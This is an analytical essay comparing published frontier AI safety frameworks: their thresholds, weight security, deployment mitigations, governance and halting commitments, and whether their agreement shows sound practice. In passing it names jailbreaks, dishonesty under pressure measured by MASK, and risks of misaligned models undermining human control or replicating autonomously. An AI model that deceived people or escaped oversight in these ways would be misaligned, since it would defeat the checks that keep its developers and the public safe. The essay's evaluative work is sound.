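# Agreement among frontier AI developers' safety frameworks as evidence of settled practice

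## What frontier safety frameworks are and what "settled practice" would mean

A frontier safety framework is a public document in which an AI developer describes how it will look for dangerous abilities in its most capable models and what it will do when it finds them. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The frameworks address extreme harms, such as weapons that kill large numbers of people, attacks on critical computer systems, or models that escape human control. In the earliest of these documents, Anthropic (2023) was concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

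Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The frameworks have much in common, and all twelve include some safeguard on models in use. Such agreement among rival companies in several countries may be evidence that the measures are sound, because rivals often agree when they have found something true. But firms also agree for worse reasons, and the history of these documents gives some grounds for suspecting that they did so here.

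### How the frameworks arose

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy during 2023 in talks with several parties. "Scaling" is shorthand for increasing what AI systems can do. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published on 26 September, asked any developer to answer five questions: which test results would show that a model had become too dangerous to scale further, which protections would contain the danger, how the developer would catch warning signs early, whether it was ready to stop if its protections lagged behind, and how outsiders could tell that it had kept its commitments.

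Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September, a week before METR's page went up, but Anthropic credited ARC Evals in its announcement with originating the approach and inspiring its own version. The general proposal and the first framework came out of the same conversations.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and, after readers worried that it might seem to think otherwise, added that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also suggested an exception under which a developer might, in some circumstances, keep scaling if it judged its competitors' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

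Anthropic modelled its scheme loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at AI Safety Level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't add much risk. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic promised to define the tests for Level 4 before training any Level 3 model, and to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It hoped that other companies would follow and that competition would improve safety, in a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*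 covered only these three companies.

Much of the later growth followed a promise to governments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's list included the large American developers, Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory undertook to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in 2025. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in an archive of AI policy documents, committed each company to four main steps:

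- set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate safeguards, would be "deemed intolerable";
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds, including by protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy the model at all;
- assign internal responsibility for all this and report on it publicly.

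The commitments are voluntary, and they let each company choose its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate". The companies therefore agreed on the topics their frameworks would cover before most of them had written one. Some of the resemblance among the finished frameworks results from that agreement and is little evidence of their quality.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty signatories. METR's twelve are ten of the original sixteen plus Magic and NVIDIA, two of the later four. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also covers the other eight signatories. Six of them, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework when METR compiled the index. IBM had instead summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,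 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, so most of these documents are less than two years old.

### The four main components

A frontier safety framework is built on a conditional commitment, which Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states as "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release, or development itself, until they are. Developers therefore do not have to apply heavy safeguards to harmless models. People who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can also sign the same document, since a pessimist expects to need the mitigations soon and a sceptic expects to run some tests and carry on.

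In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a new language model, Alder, and has a framework with a clause on biological weapons.

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Alder's developer has set its threshold at the point where the model could guide someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology to a working biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used thresholds of roughly this kind. Testing whether Alder has crossed this threshold is harder than defining it. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, the ideal experiment would give novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in organism or, much more often, written questions about biology.

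The written questions are easier than the real task, so if Alder had failed them, the developer could fairly have concluded that the model was well short of the threshold. Alder passes, but that shows very little. Anthropic has described the same problem with its own models. They pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that it is high. A cautious developer leaves a margin and acts when a model comes near the threshold. Alder's developer also runs a slower trial, in which novices with access to Alder do clearly better at the stand-in tasks than novices without it, and the developer treats the threshold as crossed.

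**Weight security.** The next step comes before any customer uses the model. Anyone who copies Alder's weights can run the model and retrain it until it no longer refuses anything. Anthropic's first policy therefore separated the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, and attached security requirements to possession. The standard for a Level 3 model was that criminals and other non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and that states should be able to do so only at significant expense. Most of the measures are ordinary practice in high-grade computer security. Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 included temporary access that several people must authorise, tight controls on the software that staff may run, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. Alder's developer takes similar measures.

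**Deployment mitigations** are the safeguards on a model in use. Alder's developer trains it to refuse requests for help with weapons, but users regularly find wording that gets around this training ("jailbreaks"), so the developer adds further layers. In the Anthropic plans, these were limits on who gets which version of the model, automatic filters on requests and answers, slower monitoring of finished conversations, and a procedure for patching each new jailbreak. The developer then hires people to attack all of these safeguards together, a practice known as red-teaming. Promising to pass such a test is a much stronger commitment than promising to hold one. Anthropic drew this distinction in 2023, when it committed not to release a Level 3 model if expert attackers could demonstrate any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse.

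**Governance review.** Someone has to decide whether the tests were good enough and the safeguards strong enough, and someone should check that the framework was followed. At Alder's developer, a safety team writes up the evidence, a committee of senior staff approves or refuses release, and the board hears about it. Arrangements vary among real developers. Any change to Anthropic's first policy needed the approval of its board, after consultation with a separate trust that has a role in the company's governance. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group approves the account of how each harm could occur. METR had also wanted outsiders to be able to verify compliance, because the members of committees like Alder's work for the company that wants to sell the model.

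If the filters keep failing, the developer does not release Alder. If it cannot secure the weights, under METR's original proposal the developer must protect them as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves.

### Written down, followed, shown to work

Calling all this settled practice makes three claims: that the frameworks contain similar commitments, that developers carry them out, and that doing so provides the intended protection. Suppose every lease in a street of rented flats requires the landlord to test the smoke alarm each month. The landlords might still never visit. If they do test the alarms every month, the beep shows that the battery and the sounder work, but not that smoke from the kitchen will reach an alarm at the far end of the hall, or that the alarm will wake a heavy sleeper behind a closed door.

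It is easiest to show that firms have written the measures down, because anyone can read the twelve documents, but even the documents change. Anthropic reached version 3.3 of its policy in May 2026. Three months earlier, it had dropped its pledge to stop training when a model reached a threshold that its safety measures could not meet, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

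A written framework doesn't show whether the firm follows it, and the public usually depends on the firm to find out. Anthropic (2026) still lists, in its log of policy versions, the lapses it found after the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged the added risk minimal, and the lapses do look minor. But the second is still a concern, because a test that understates what a model can do may fail to trigger the safeguards the framework requires.

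A firm could also follow its framework fully and still fail to prevent the harm. Alder's filters might block every direct request but miss a user who splits the question into many innocent-looking ones. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards remains uncertain, partly because researchers lack shared ways to measure it. A safeguard may also work to some extent without being adequate. To be adequate, it must keep the risk at a level that the people exposed to it could reasonably accept.

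A practice is fully settled only when firms have widely adopted it, actually follow it, and have shown that it works. Agreement among published frameworks is direct evidence only of adoption. Any inference from that agreement about whether firms follow the practice or whether it works depends on why the frameworks agree.

### Three explanations

The leases on a street might all require monthly smoke alarm tests for different reasons. Each landlord may have thought about fires and concluded that an untested alarm is nearly useless. They may all have downloaded the same template. Or they may have been willing to promise the test because pressing a button once a month takes so little effort, while none of them included a clause on sprinklers, which would save more lives.

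The same explanations are possible for frontier safety frameworks. The most favourable is that the shared measures are sound practice. The developers know their models better than anyone, and a dangerous ability can reach the outside world through theft or misuse of the model, so any careful engineer would arrive at weight security and deployment mitigations. The second is that the firms imitated one another, so the twelve documents amount to a single opinion. This is easy to believe because the frameworks share origins in METR's proposal and the Seoul outline. The third is that the frameworks contain only what every firm would accept, and more demanding promises were either never included or later dropped.

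Frameworks may agree because the measures are sound, because firms copied each other, or because firms kept only what everyone could accept. These explanations can overlap, since a firm may copy a measure that happens to be sound and cheap, but they lead to different expectations. If the measures are sound, there should be evidence that they work, and the frameworks should agree on demanding details as well as headings. If firms copied each other, the documents should share wording and gaps. If firms kept only what everyone could accept, they should agree most where compliance costs least, and back away when it begins to cost more.

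Whether the companies' agreement reflects settled practice has started to matter outside the companies, because laws now refer to their frameworks. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act take a similar approach. The companies' frameworks served as a foundation for all three laws, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic called its 2023 commitments a "current best guess". If the other firms mostly copied that guess, a legislature that mistook their agreement for independent expert judgement would be writing one company's early estimate into law.

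## What the published frameworks share and where they differ

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked each of the twelve frameworks for nine elements and named the companies whose documents contained them.

| Element | What it is | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations | Safeguards on a model in use, such as refusal training and filters | 12 | None |
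| Accountability | Internal or outside oversight of whether the company carries out its framework | 12 | None |
| Update policy | An intention to revise the framework, with a procedure for doing so | 12 | None |
| Weight security | Measures against theft of the model's weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | Levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
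| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment not to release a model whose safeguards are not ready | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often the company tests its models | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop building a model whose safeguards are not ready | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

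The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four. Two of the three elements found in every framework, accountability and the update policy, concern how a company runs its framework rather than what it does about a dangerous model. The elements most often missing are the commitments to stop work and the testing that would show when to stop.

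METR's method produced part of this pattern. METR drew its nine elements from the three frameworks it covered in August 2024, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in March 2025 it looked for the same elements in nine newer frameworks. The counts therefore measure how closely the newer frameworks resemble the original three. Those three were bound to have every element unless they later removed one, and the table would omit any safeguard that only the newer frameworks shared.

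### The same element, different commitments

Eleven companies promise to protect their model weights, but they aim to stop different kinds of attackers. In the excerpts that METR collected, xAI claims its security can stop a motivated attacker without state backing. Microsoft's standard for high-risk models covers most cybercrime groups and insiders, whereas Anthropic's 2025 standard left out sophisticated insiders. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, aims to stop even state-sponsored thieves at the second of its four security levels and above.

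Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that grades security by the strength of the attacker it can resist. It recommends level 2 for models that cross its biological and cyber thresholds, level 3 for models that greatly speed up AI development, and level 4 for models that could automate it. It says the whole industry would have to adopt level 4 together. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from hacking only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

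The commitments to stop vary even more. Microsoft commits to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. G42 restricts deployment if its deployment safeguards fall short and pauses development if its security does. Amazon promises only to hold back release. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group can find the safeguards insufficient, but the chief executive makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. NVIDIA is among the eight companies with conditions for halting development because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though the excerpt does not define when a pause would be necessary.

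xAI qualifies for halting deployment through two numerical tests. It will release a model if the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The other test is MASK, which compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and here the model must be dishonest less than half the time. The biology test measures how often a model refuses, while most other companies' thresholds concern what a model could do if nothing held it back. A model that could design a new pathogen would pass xAI's test if it turned away 96 of every 100 restricted questions.

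The frameworks differ in how often developers test their models and in what triggers a test. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test every three months, or sooner if a model's performance rises sixfold. Microsoft tests at least every six months. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements or a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Magic, a coding-model start-up, had not trained a frontier model when it wrote its policy and promised a full testing programme once its models passed 50 per cent on a public coding benchmark. G42 will presume that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on open benchmarks than another developer's model that is known to be safely below it, which means relying on someone else's tests.

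Seven companies promise to draw out a model's full ability in tests, but they commit to different levels of effort. Anthropic's 2025 policy and OpenAI's framework both provide for tests on versions of a model that rarely or never refuse, since an attacker might jailbreak the public version or steal the weights. OpenAI treats even those results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google DeepMind commits to less. It will "seek to equip" the model with suitable tools and supporting software during tests.

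### Five thresholds for biological weapons

Biological risk is the best area for comparing thresholds because nearly every company names it and several define it closely. Each definition specifies who gets help, the baseline for measuring how much the model adds, and what the person can then do. The table gives the lowest level at which each of five companies would require strong safeguards, in the wording of 2025. Anthropic's baseline comes from the policy text in METR's March 2025 edition, and the rest comes from the December edition.

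| Company and level | Who is helped | Compared with what | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Online resources as of 2023 | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | The tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
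| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, High (must not release) and Critical (must stop development) | For its least demanding scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill | For Critical, any other means, since the model must "uniquely enable" the scenario | Carry out the complex laboratory work behind known weapons of medium impact |
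| Microsoft, High | Someone with a science or engineering education, or a PhD-level expert | No date given; information already public rates as Low | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat, or for the expert a novel one |

The frameworks often use different names for the same kind of person in the second column. A biology student counts as a "novice" for OpenAI and as a "medium-skilled actor" for Microsoft, which has a separate, higher level for models that help low-skilled actors. But the differences in the other columns can change the outcome, as in the case of Alder, the hypothetical model from the previous section.

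Suppose Alder gives the student far better help than anything available in 2021, but no better than a rival's model that anyone can download. Under OpenAI's wording, Alder crosses the High threshold. It probably crosses Google DeepMind's threshold too, if the likely harm is large enough, because Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. It would not meet Meta's Critical level, because with the rival's model available, Alder does not "uniquely" enable the attack. Meta could still withhold it under the High level, which applies when a model gives significant help without fully enabling a scenario. Amazon's baseline also moves, since it counts only help beyond other publicly available research or tools. A moving baseline makes the threshold harder to reach each time a rival releases a better public model, whereas a baseline fixed in 2021 or 2023 does not.

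Now suppose that Alder is useless to students but makes it easier for a poorly funded scientist with a doctorate to reproduce a known pathogen. Microsoft would rate this as Medium and add no further safeguards, because Medium is the level to which it tries to reduce riskier models. OpenAI's High and Critical levels would not apply, because High concerns novices and Critical requires a novel threat or a model that can complete the laboratory work without a person. Google DeepMind's level might apply, because it classifies attackers by their resources rather than their education.

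The frameworks differ on how they would treat a model that could help a small group obtain a radiological device. Google DeepMind and Microsoft include radiological weapons in their thresholds, as Anthropic did in 2025. Meta's framework covers only chemical and biological agents. OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological threats in a "research category", meaning it studies them but has set no threshold.

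All these judgements also depend on unquantified words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe". Two companies could therefore test the same model, follow their frameworks faithfully and reach opposite decisions about releasing it, yet METR's table would still show both as having capability thresholds. Companies could be more exact. Magic's threshold for cyberattacks, for example, includes a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown software flaws, and a substantial chance that a computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing could break critical infrastructure.

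### Which risks the frameworks cover

METR names biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common risks in the frameworks. Eleven of the twelve companies, all but Cohere, include biological risks in some form. Cyberattacks appear nearly as often, although Anthropic's 2025 policy listed them only as a capability to investigate, with no threshold.

Automated AI research, in which models do the work of improving AI, might outpace human oversight. Only six frameworks list it as a risk: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta treats it as something that could increase a model's other dangerous abilities. The thresholds also differ so much that a model might pass OpenAI's long before Amazon's. A model reaches OpenAI's High level when its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, equals that of giving each OpenAI researcher a capable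 mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's lower level in 2025 was full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Google DeepMind's upper level requires a model that could replace any team at Google working on AI capabilities, at similar cost, and Amazon's threshold requires full automation of frontier research, development and deployment.

The lists differ beyond these three risks. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA include manipulation, the use of a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a harmful scale. Google DeepMind also has an exploratory approach to misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend and might undermine human control. Naver and xAI list a broader category, loss of control. Magic has a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and pay its own running costs. Anthropic had one too, but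 in October 2024 it turned this into a checkpoint that prompted more testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on manipulation in 2025. METR's March list of risks includes persuasion for OpenAI but not for Google DeepMind. By December, OpenAI had removed persuasion and Google DeepMind had added harmful manipulation. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, a reason thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found unconvincing. If careful thinking about these models led every firm to the same list of dangers, two of the best-informed firms should not have diverged here. However, one of them may have been wrong, and the divergence matters less for biology, where the firms agree.

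### Outliers and absentees

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, focuses its framework mainly on risks to its customers, including malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Its security section describes measures such as multifactor authentication and penetration testing, which are good practice for most software companies. NVIDIA assigns risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy, and lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyberattack and mass-casualty weapons. One of its deployment mitigations limits how far customers can retrain models with NVIDIA's customisation software. Naver has no capability thresholds, but it would deploy a system only if the safeguards "have proven effective".

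These three companies account for much of the lack of agreement. The other nine frameworks all include capability thresholds and weight security. Excluding the three may be fair, because Cohere's document addresses a different problem from Anthropic's. But then Cohere also cannot count towards the unanimous support for deployment mitigations, since its filters may have little to do with catastrophic misuse.

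The table omits developers that had no framework to compare. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the Seoul commitments but had no framework in METR's index. Of the twenty signatories, only twelve have frameworks that include deployment mitigations, and only seven have frameworks that include full capability elicitation. The index also excludes developers that never signed, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agreement is therefore among companies that chose to write a framework, and these are probably the companies most inclined to accept what frameworks usually contain.

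### Changes since December 2025

METR compared Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, which replaced a draft from February 2025. The details above for these four companies date from December 2025, and any of them may have revised its framework since. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made changes that affect the comparison.

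Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was completely rewritten in February and reached Version 3.4 on 8 July. It has four thresholds. One keeps the familiar test of whether a model helps people with basic technical training, but now covers only chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Another concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The other two cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack, so Anthropic has moved away from the common list on that risk, while joining Google DeepMind on another.

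Anthropic's threshold for automated research has also risen. It now requires either a model that can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress at about double its earlier pace for reasons likely to involve automation.

Several of METR's counts depend on how one reads the new text:

- **Halting deployment and development.** The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied deploying or storing a model past a threshold to having the required safeguards, with interim measures if those were late. Version 3.4 commits the company to delay in only two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead of all competitors. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Both apply only to models that cross the automated research threshold,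 so a model like Alder, dangerous in biology alone, would trigger no promise to delay. Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections for such a model, or stronger ones, and would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. A strict reader would reduce the count for deployment from nine to eight and the count for development from eight to seven.
- **Full capability elicitation.** The earlier policy required tests on models without their safety training, with extra tools and further training. The current one requires "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, but no longer sets out how to draw out a model's abilities. On a strict reading the count falls from seven to six.
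- **Evaluation timing.** Anthropic now has a schedule for reports instead of one for tests. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed.
- **Accountability.** The provisions here have grown. Anthropic must obtain a published outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated research threshold. The trust that helps to govern the company approves the reviewers, and at least 200 employees receive the full report.

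OpenAI's position is harder to summarise because it now has two documents. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices match new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and called the older document its foundation. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice, which guides companies on complying with the AI Act, must consider. In meeting these legal requirements, OpenAI returned manipulation to its published tiers a year after dropping persuasion, and gave nuclear and radiological weapons a tier. Future counts may show more agreement on these risks simply because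 companies are answering to the same regulator.

OpenAI is also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. It announced the rewrite in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that much of the text dates back to 2023. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework. In that version, OpenAI had expected to revise the document again before any model reached Critical.

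### What the counts leave out

A count of elements shows only which companies mention them. Microsoft's undertaking to pause and NVIDIA's reference to pausing "when necessary" count equally, and the total doesn't show whether a threshold would ever trigger. Deciding whether an element is present also takes judgement. Between March and December 2025, METR raised the count for deployment mitigations from eleven to twelve by adding Cohere, for halting development from seven to eight by adding NVIDIA, and for accountability from ten to twelve by adding NVIDIA and xAI. xAI had published a new version in the meantime, but METR's index of revision dates lists no revisions for Cohere or NVIDIA, so apparently their documents had stayed the same and METR read them more generously. For evaluation timing, METR added Meta and removed xAI, which left the count at nine.

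The same problem can hide a change in the other direction. A reader who counts NVIDIA's phrase as a condition for halting development would also have to count Anthropic's two narrow scenarios, and could count "significant effort" as a commitment to elicitation. On that reading, Anthropic's framework still has all nine elements in Version 3.4, as it did in December 2025.

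## The case that the agreement reflects sound practice

The elements that the frameworks share are ordinary. Any organisation that handles something dangerous, such as an airline or a maker of medical devices, has to find out what could go wrong, judge how serious it would be, reduce the danger and put someone in charge. If a Korean internet company and an American chip designer reach similar answers, outside experts endorse those answers and governments write them into law, the simplest explanation may be that the answers are right.

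Supporters have put parts of this case strongly. In *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the measures that recur in laws and company commitments as "a foundational baseline of responsible frontier AI oversight". In *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, called capability thresholds "current best practice".

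### The steps of risk management

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of how far the frameworks resemble ordinary risk management. It compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, mainly ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. Committees write these standards by consensus, and industries such as aviation and medical devices have used this kind of standard for decades.

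| Step in the standards | What the frameworks mostly do | What they mostly leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the foreseeable risks | Name a fixed set, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | A process for finding risks that are not on the list |
| Set criteria for how much risk is too much | Define capability thresholds | Reasons for the choice, and a link to likelihood and severity |
| Analyse each risk | Test the model, sometimes with studies of how an attacker might use it | A way to turn test scores into an estimate of real-world risk |
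| Evaluate the result against the criteria | Compare the model with the thresholds and decide what to do | An account of what the decision-makers consider and how |
| Treat the risk | Apply deployment mitigations and security measures | A plan for carrying them out |
| Govern the whole process | Assign responsibility, revise the framework, set up channels for reporting breaches | A commitment of enough staff and money |

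Every step has a counterpart, so if the developer of the hypothetical model Alder followed its framework, it would do roughly what ISO 31000 recommends. The frameworks also go further in places. Some companies run a quick check for early signs of a dangerous ability and start fuller testing only if they find them. Some invite outsiders to test the model, or release it in stages. Ziosi and colleagues rarely found such measures in the standards, which committees wrote with narrower systems in mind and revise only every few years. The developers seem to have put some thought into adapting an established method to a new technology.

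The difficulty is in the third column. In the standards, risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Aviation limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, and an engineer can check a design against that number. Alder's threshold establishes only that the model could help a student make a weapon. It doesn't establish how many people would try, how many would succeed or how many others would die, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on those quantities. The Forum acknowledged in its 2024 brief that capability was serving as a proxy for risk, and that the right kind of threshold was still a matter of research.

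The match with the standards is also weaker evidence of sound practice than it appears, because the steps are general enough to apply to an airliner or a heart valve. A developer could follow every step and still choose a bad threshold. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, judged that current approaches "often lack the systematic rigor found in other high-risk industries".

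Other analysts have sorted the frameworks under much the same headings. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses identification, assessment, mitigation and governance. Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025) combine the first two in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. Their paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is often the first reference for what a good framework contains. They aimed to summarise what companies, governments and researchers currently think makes a framework effective, as a starting point for discussion. They did not claim to have tested whether any practice reduces risk.

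These analyses also overlap. Ben Bucknall is an author of both the institute's paper and the comparison with ISO standards. Ziosi and colleagues cite the institute's paper, the Forum's brief and METR's count together when they observe that the frameworks share common elements. The three citations are useful, but they all rest on the same few company documents.

### Different businesses, similar answers

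Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell frontier AI, while for Google, Microsoft and Meta it is one product among many. The companies assign responsibility differently as a result. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, Google has an AGI Safety Council, and Microsoft leaves the decisions to executive officers. Most of the companies still agreed on whether to test for weapons knowledge and guard model weights, although companies with such different structures could easily have disagreed.

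The Frontier Model Forum went as far as anyone in the industry towards declaring a consensus. Its brief listed five components of a safety framework: identifying risks, setting thresholds, assessing models against them, mitigation and governance. But it called these "a preliminary consensus among member firms" about how to structure a framework. Only a handful of companies had published a framework at the time, and the brief cited four. The Forum also saw no broad agreement on which risks frameworks should cover beyond CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

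The Forum reported that every existing framework promised action, such as restricting development and release, if a model crossed a threshold before effective safeguards were ready. By December 2025, METR's comparison included several frameworks with no commitment to withhold a model or to stop development. The consensus on halting therefore weakened as more firms joined, while the consensus on deployment mitigations held. The variety of firms is a reason to trust the consensus on mitigations more than the one on halting.

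The Forum had also recommended that companies explain why they chose their thresholds. Nearly a year later, Ziosi and colleagues found that the five best-established frameworks tended not to justify their thresholds explicitly. Anthropic's framework was among the clearest, but its analogy with biosafety levels does little to explain why any level begins where it does.

### What the experts endorsed

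Specialists backed most of the shared measures before the frameworks existed. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed leading experts from 26 April to 8 May 2023, more than four months before Anthropic's first policy took effect. They asked about "AGI labs", companies trying to build AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. Comparisons between groups used 25 respondents from the companies, 13 from universities and 13 from think tanks and non-profits.

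Respondents rated up to fifty statements about what the companies should do, from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2 per cent of them agreed with a statement and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Several statements closely match elements of today's frameworks.

| What the companies should do | Mean rating | Closest shared element |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Capability thresholds |
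| Put safety restrictions on how people use models | 1.8 | Deployment mitigations |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | Accountability |
| Protect against espionage | 1.6 | Weight security |
| Pause development on finding dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | Conditions for halting development |
| Have a board committee on risk | 1.4 | Accountability |

The date matters because these experts could not have been approving finished frameworks out of familiarity. But they were partly approving existing habits, since Schuett and colleagues took some of their statements from what the companies already did or planned to do. Company staff also agreed with the fifty statements more strongly on average than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). Schuett and colleagues suggested that people closer to the technology support the practices more, but people may also tend to support what their employers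 do. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it did not collect respondents' reasons.

The survey's statements were worded abstractly, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that this had raised agreement. They considered the abstract wording "a feature, not a bug", since others could later work out the details of practices with broad support. But the frameworks now differ on those details. An expert who agreed that companies should test for dangerous capabilities had not endorsed OpenAI's baseline over Meta's, or testing every six months over every three.

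The experts surveyed also came from AI safety and governance. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured people they knew, and suggested that later surveys include safety engineers and specialists from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A wider sample would have helped, because many of the experts whose approval supports the frameworks apparently did not know the discipline that the frameworks are said to follow. When asked about enterprise risk management, with ISO 31000 as an example, 25.5 per cent answered "I don't know", the highest share for any statement.

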